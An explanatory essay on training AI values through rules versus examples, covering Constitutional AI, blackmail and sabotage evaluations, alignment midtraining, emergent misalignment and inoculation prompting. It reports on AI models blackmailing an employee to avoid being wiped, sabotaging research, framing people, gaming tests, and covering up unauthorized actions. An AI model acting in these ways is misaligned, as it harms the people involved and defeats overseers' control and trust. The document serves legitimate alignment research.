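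In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which relies on a list of principles in plain language. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers using the principles, then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, which replaced much of the work of human raters. The principles affected the final model mostly through examples, since it trained on answers that the model had already corrected.

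Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority over its other guidance and training, and warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The company now trains models on text about the constitution as well as on examples of good answers. Anthropic researchers have proposed model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on such text before it sees the examples, to shape what it learns from them.

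### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system reads a company's email and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. Some models tried to blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated what kind of training prevents this. Three tests measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so an average of 22 percent of the time.

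The researchers first wrote many dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses. In the new responses, the assistant still made acceptable choices but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values when explaining them. After training on them, the rate was about 3 percent.

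In another set of training conversations, the user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. One user, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid, asked how much of the network automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. The limit was 10 percent, set after an automated response accidentally cut off power to 47,000 customers, but attackers were exploiting the delay. The assistant declined to name a new limit because the people responsible for the grid should choose it. It suggested finding out what had caused the earlier accident, speeding up approvals, and letting automated systems act alone only where they could easily undo the effects.

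The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

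Advice worked as well as dilemmas with ethical reasoning and needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training, so the format can't explain why advice worked.

The second and third rows of the table are the best evidence that reasons help, because the assistant behaved acceptably in both sets of examples. But the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, perhaps by making the assistant consider more options. A stricter experiment would keep each choice the same and replace its explanation with an equally careful but irrelevant one. The reasons were also part of the examples, so the comparison is between examples of good conduct with and without explanations. The model did not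 learn from a rule alone in either case.

More varied examples can help even without better explanations. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which a user made a harmful request, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved somewhat faster on the three tests. A model that has seen harmful requests only in simple chats may learn to refuse them only there, but it can learn from more varied examples that the setting doesn't matter.

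### Talking about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on artificial documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution. They asked for some of the documents to be neutral or critical. The documents that worked best either looked like ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on her country's constitution. The documents are close to what Heyes calls norm commentary, because they discuss the principles instead of just stating them.

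The researchers combined such documents with stories about AI systems that behave well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent in a series of experiments separate from the one in the table. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included the characters' thoughts and reasons, which a camera could not have recorded. The researchers aren't sure whether including those thoughts and reasons was essential, or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

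Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, which is a clue to why stories might matter. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes. The new stories gave it different expectations.

### How far the lessons carried

A model might do well on the three tests without behaving differently in other situations, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that covered a broader range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of those they compared. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

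Anthropic's publicly released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

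Other researchers have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model. The first trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action in fictional scenarios, the second on the same number about AI systems that choose the wrong action, and the third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

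On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good conduct first and the one trained on bad conduct last. In more realistic conversations, those two behaved about equally well on all but two tests. The copy trained on good conduct did better on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad conduct did better on a test of concern for people's well-being. When the copies carried out tasks on their own as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

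These documents also explained why the AI system had avoided the alternative, so adding reasons to examples isn't always enough. The amount of text doesn't easily explain why the results differ from Anthropic's, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest collections were about that size. But Anthropic's documents described the intended character of the model being trained, while OpenAI's were about invented AI systems. The two companies also used different models and different later training. OpenAI's blackmail result was in the same direction as Anthropic's, but training on documents showing bad conduct also improved blackmail scores compared with training on neither kind, so reading about the problem at all may have helped.

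Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that such training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

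### The same code for a different purpose

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. The models learned to write such code, but they also became more likely to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't arise when the training requests presented the insecure code as educational. The stated purpose therefore changed what the models learned about how to behave outside programming, even though the assistant's conduct in the examples was the same.

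Bayes's rule suggests why. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security hole in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident in 1 percent. One flawed program then raises the odds that the assistant is malicious by a factor of 50. But if the user asked for a flawed program to show to a class, both kinds of assistant might supply one 95 percent of the time, so the flaw would be no evidence of malice.

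Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested a related idea, which they called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained models on insecure code again, but put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. When they tested the models without the instruction, far fewer answers were misaligned, although the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction describing the assistant's habit of making subtle errors also worked. A similar one saying only that users often ask for code did not, so the meaning of the added words mattered.

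The instruction explains why the assistant writes bad code but, unlike a class exercise, doesn't excuse it. So a stated purpose can make a difference even if models don't learn that a good purpose justifies insecure code. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

The method also works on harmless habits. The researchers trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model would pick up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the model learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half,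 the model reliably answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in four settings, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained models on programs that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, and changed the requests to ask for such programs explicitly. The models then learned less of the cheating but still learned most of the intended skill.

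A few added words can therefore limit where a model applies what the examples teach, without erasing it. But Tan and colleagues found that a brief instruction about writing code, given after training, could still bring out the broader misalignment. They also found that small changes in wording mattered. Instructions that mentioned "malice" worked better than those that only mentioned being "evil".

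### What a rule leaves open

Developers might have difficulty replacing examples with written rules, because a learner can interpret a rule differently from the person who stated it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way.

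Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits the teacher's rule, but it also fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that." Stating the rule doesn't rule out the second reading, because that is what the pupil took "add 2" to mean. The teacher could explain that he must take the same step every time, but the pupil thinks he has. Any further explanation will also use words he could take in an unexpected way.

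Wittgenstein answers that following a rule is a practice. People receive similar training, react to it similarly and correct one another, so nearly everyone writes 1,002 without interpreting anything. Interpretation has to stop at some point, and then people simply do what they have learned to do. Saul Kripke, in an influential 1982 reading, concluded that we can call someone's answer right or wrong only because a community could check it against its own. Critics object that a whole community might make the same mistake. Defenders can reply that a practice includes ways of catching mistakes, such as counting out the objects, but philosophers still disagree about whether this is enough.

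Ordinary rules raise the problem much sooner. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly excludes cars but doesn't settle whether roller skates are allowed. A council could add an exception for emergency vehicles, but someone would soon ask whether it covers a vet's van on its way to an injured dog. Courts decide such cases one at a time, and each decision helps people understand the rule. Public statement is the highest level of rule-following that Andrews and colleagues distinguish, but people who state a rule still depend on habits and reactions from the lower levels to apply it.

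Anthropic's advice conversations apply principles to particular cases, somewhat as court decisions do. Claude took principles from the constitution, invented situations that would test them, and wrote answers showing what each principle required. Claude could have taken "Leave important decisions to people" as a reason to tell the power company's architect nothing useful. Its answer shows a model that it can help people make a decision and still leave the decision to them.

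But Claude also corrected the answers, so it was mostly teaching itself, and if it misunderstood a principle, it could pass the misunderstanding on. Kutasov and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used an automated scoring system to choose which responses to train on. This worked worse than simply removing the responses in which the assistant had taken the harmful option. The researchers believe that the scoring system, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying good behavior in such dilemmas. In their experiments, outside correction came mainly from the tests and audits.

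### Stating a value and acting on it

A model may be able to state a rule, and even explain it well, but not act on it. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show by what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses when asked general questions with the choices it makes in detailed scenarios. The researchers expected the two to differ, since models learn from text by people who don't always act on the principles they state.

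One way to measure the gap is to rank a model's values by its answers to general questions, rank them again by its choices in scenarios, and compare the rankings. In this invented example, two models state the same priorities.

| Value | Rank in both models' statements | Rank in model 1's choices | Rank in model 2's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Kindness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
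| Loyalty | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A common measure of rank correlation is 1 − 6*D* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of values and *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Model 1 swaps its top two values, so *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Model 2 reverses the whole list, so *D* is 20 and the correlation is −1. A correlation of 0 would mean that a model's statements do not help predict its choices.

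*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that how well models' statements match their choices depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. Most tests make a model pick one of two options, even if it has no preference. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the general questions, the models' statements matched their forced choices in scenarios much better, because weak preferences no longer counted. When they allowed neutral answers in the scenarios, many models consistently answered that it depends or that both options were equally good, and the correlation fell to about zero or became negative.

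A correlation near zero doesn't show that the models ignore their stated values. If a model gives a neutral answer in 95 scenarios out of 100, the ranking inferred from its choices rests on only five scenarios and could come out in almost any order. The neutral answers may be sensible, because a short scenario often leaves out what a careful person would want to know. But a model that always answers "it depends" gives no evidence that its stated priorities guide it. Even when a model does choose, picking an option in a written scenario is not much like acting in a real situation.

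The blackmail test comes closer to measuring behavior, because the model reads and sends email. Kutasov and colleagues worried that models trained on documents about the constitution would learn to recite it without acting on it. They found that models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than improve their memory. But even after training on the large collection of documents and stories, a model blackmailed in 19 percent of trials. These models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully treating those values as its own.

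A model's explanation of its own choice may not show why it made that choice either. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. The considerations behind such a model's choices may therefore never appear in its text, so Lindsey's team also examines what happens inside the model.

### What each supplies

Stating a reason can show a learner which feature of a case mattered. Suppose an assistant at a clinic refuses to read test results to a caller. The caller hadn't proved who she was, the line was insecure, the results were provisional, and a doctor hadn't yet seen them. If only one of these facts explains the refusal, a learner might need three more examples, each changing one fact, to find out which. A learner who is told that the assistant refused because the caller hadn't proved who she was doesn't need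 those examples. The learner can also apply that reason to a case that no example has shown, such as a caller who proves her identity halfway through the conversation.

Examples are better than rules at showing how much something matters. The rule "Be honest, but be kind" gives little guidance to someone whose friend has written a dull novel. Twenty examples of good feedback on bad novels would show how blunt to be, what to praise and when to stop. A longer rule could describe some of this, but writing it would mean putting into words a skill that people mostly learn by practice. Examples can also correct a badly worded rule if they show a sensible person making an exception to it.

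Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on both demonstrations and the principles behind them seems to work best. Their experiments support this for Claude, but OpenAI's results show that the choice of text matters and that the benefits may not carry over to realistic tasks. Both companies had already trained their models on many arguments about honesty and harm, so a short explanation could build on much that the models had already learned.

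A false explanation can also change what a model learns. Tan and colleagues trained one model on examples of an assistant with odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These harmless examples also produced some misalignment, and describing the assistant as malicious and evil reduced it, although nothing in the examples was evil. If their account of the mechanism is right, the wrong explanation could also weaken what a model learns from good examples. A model trained on a thousand acts of kindness, each following an instruction to pretend to be kind, might learn to be kind mainly when asked to pretend.
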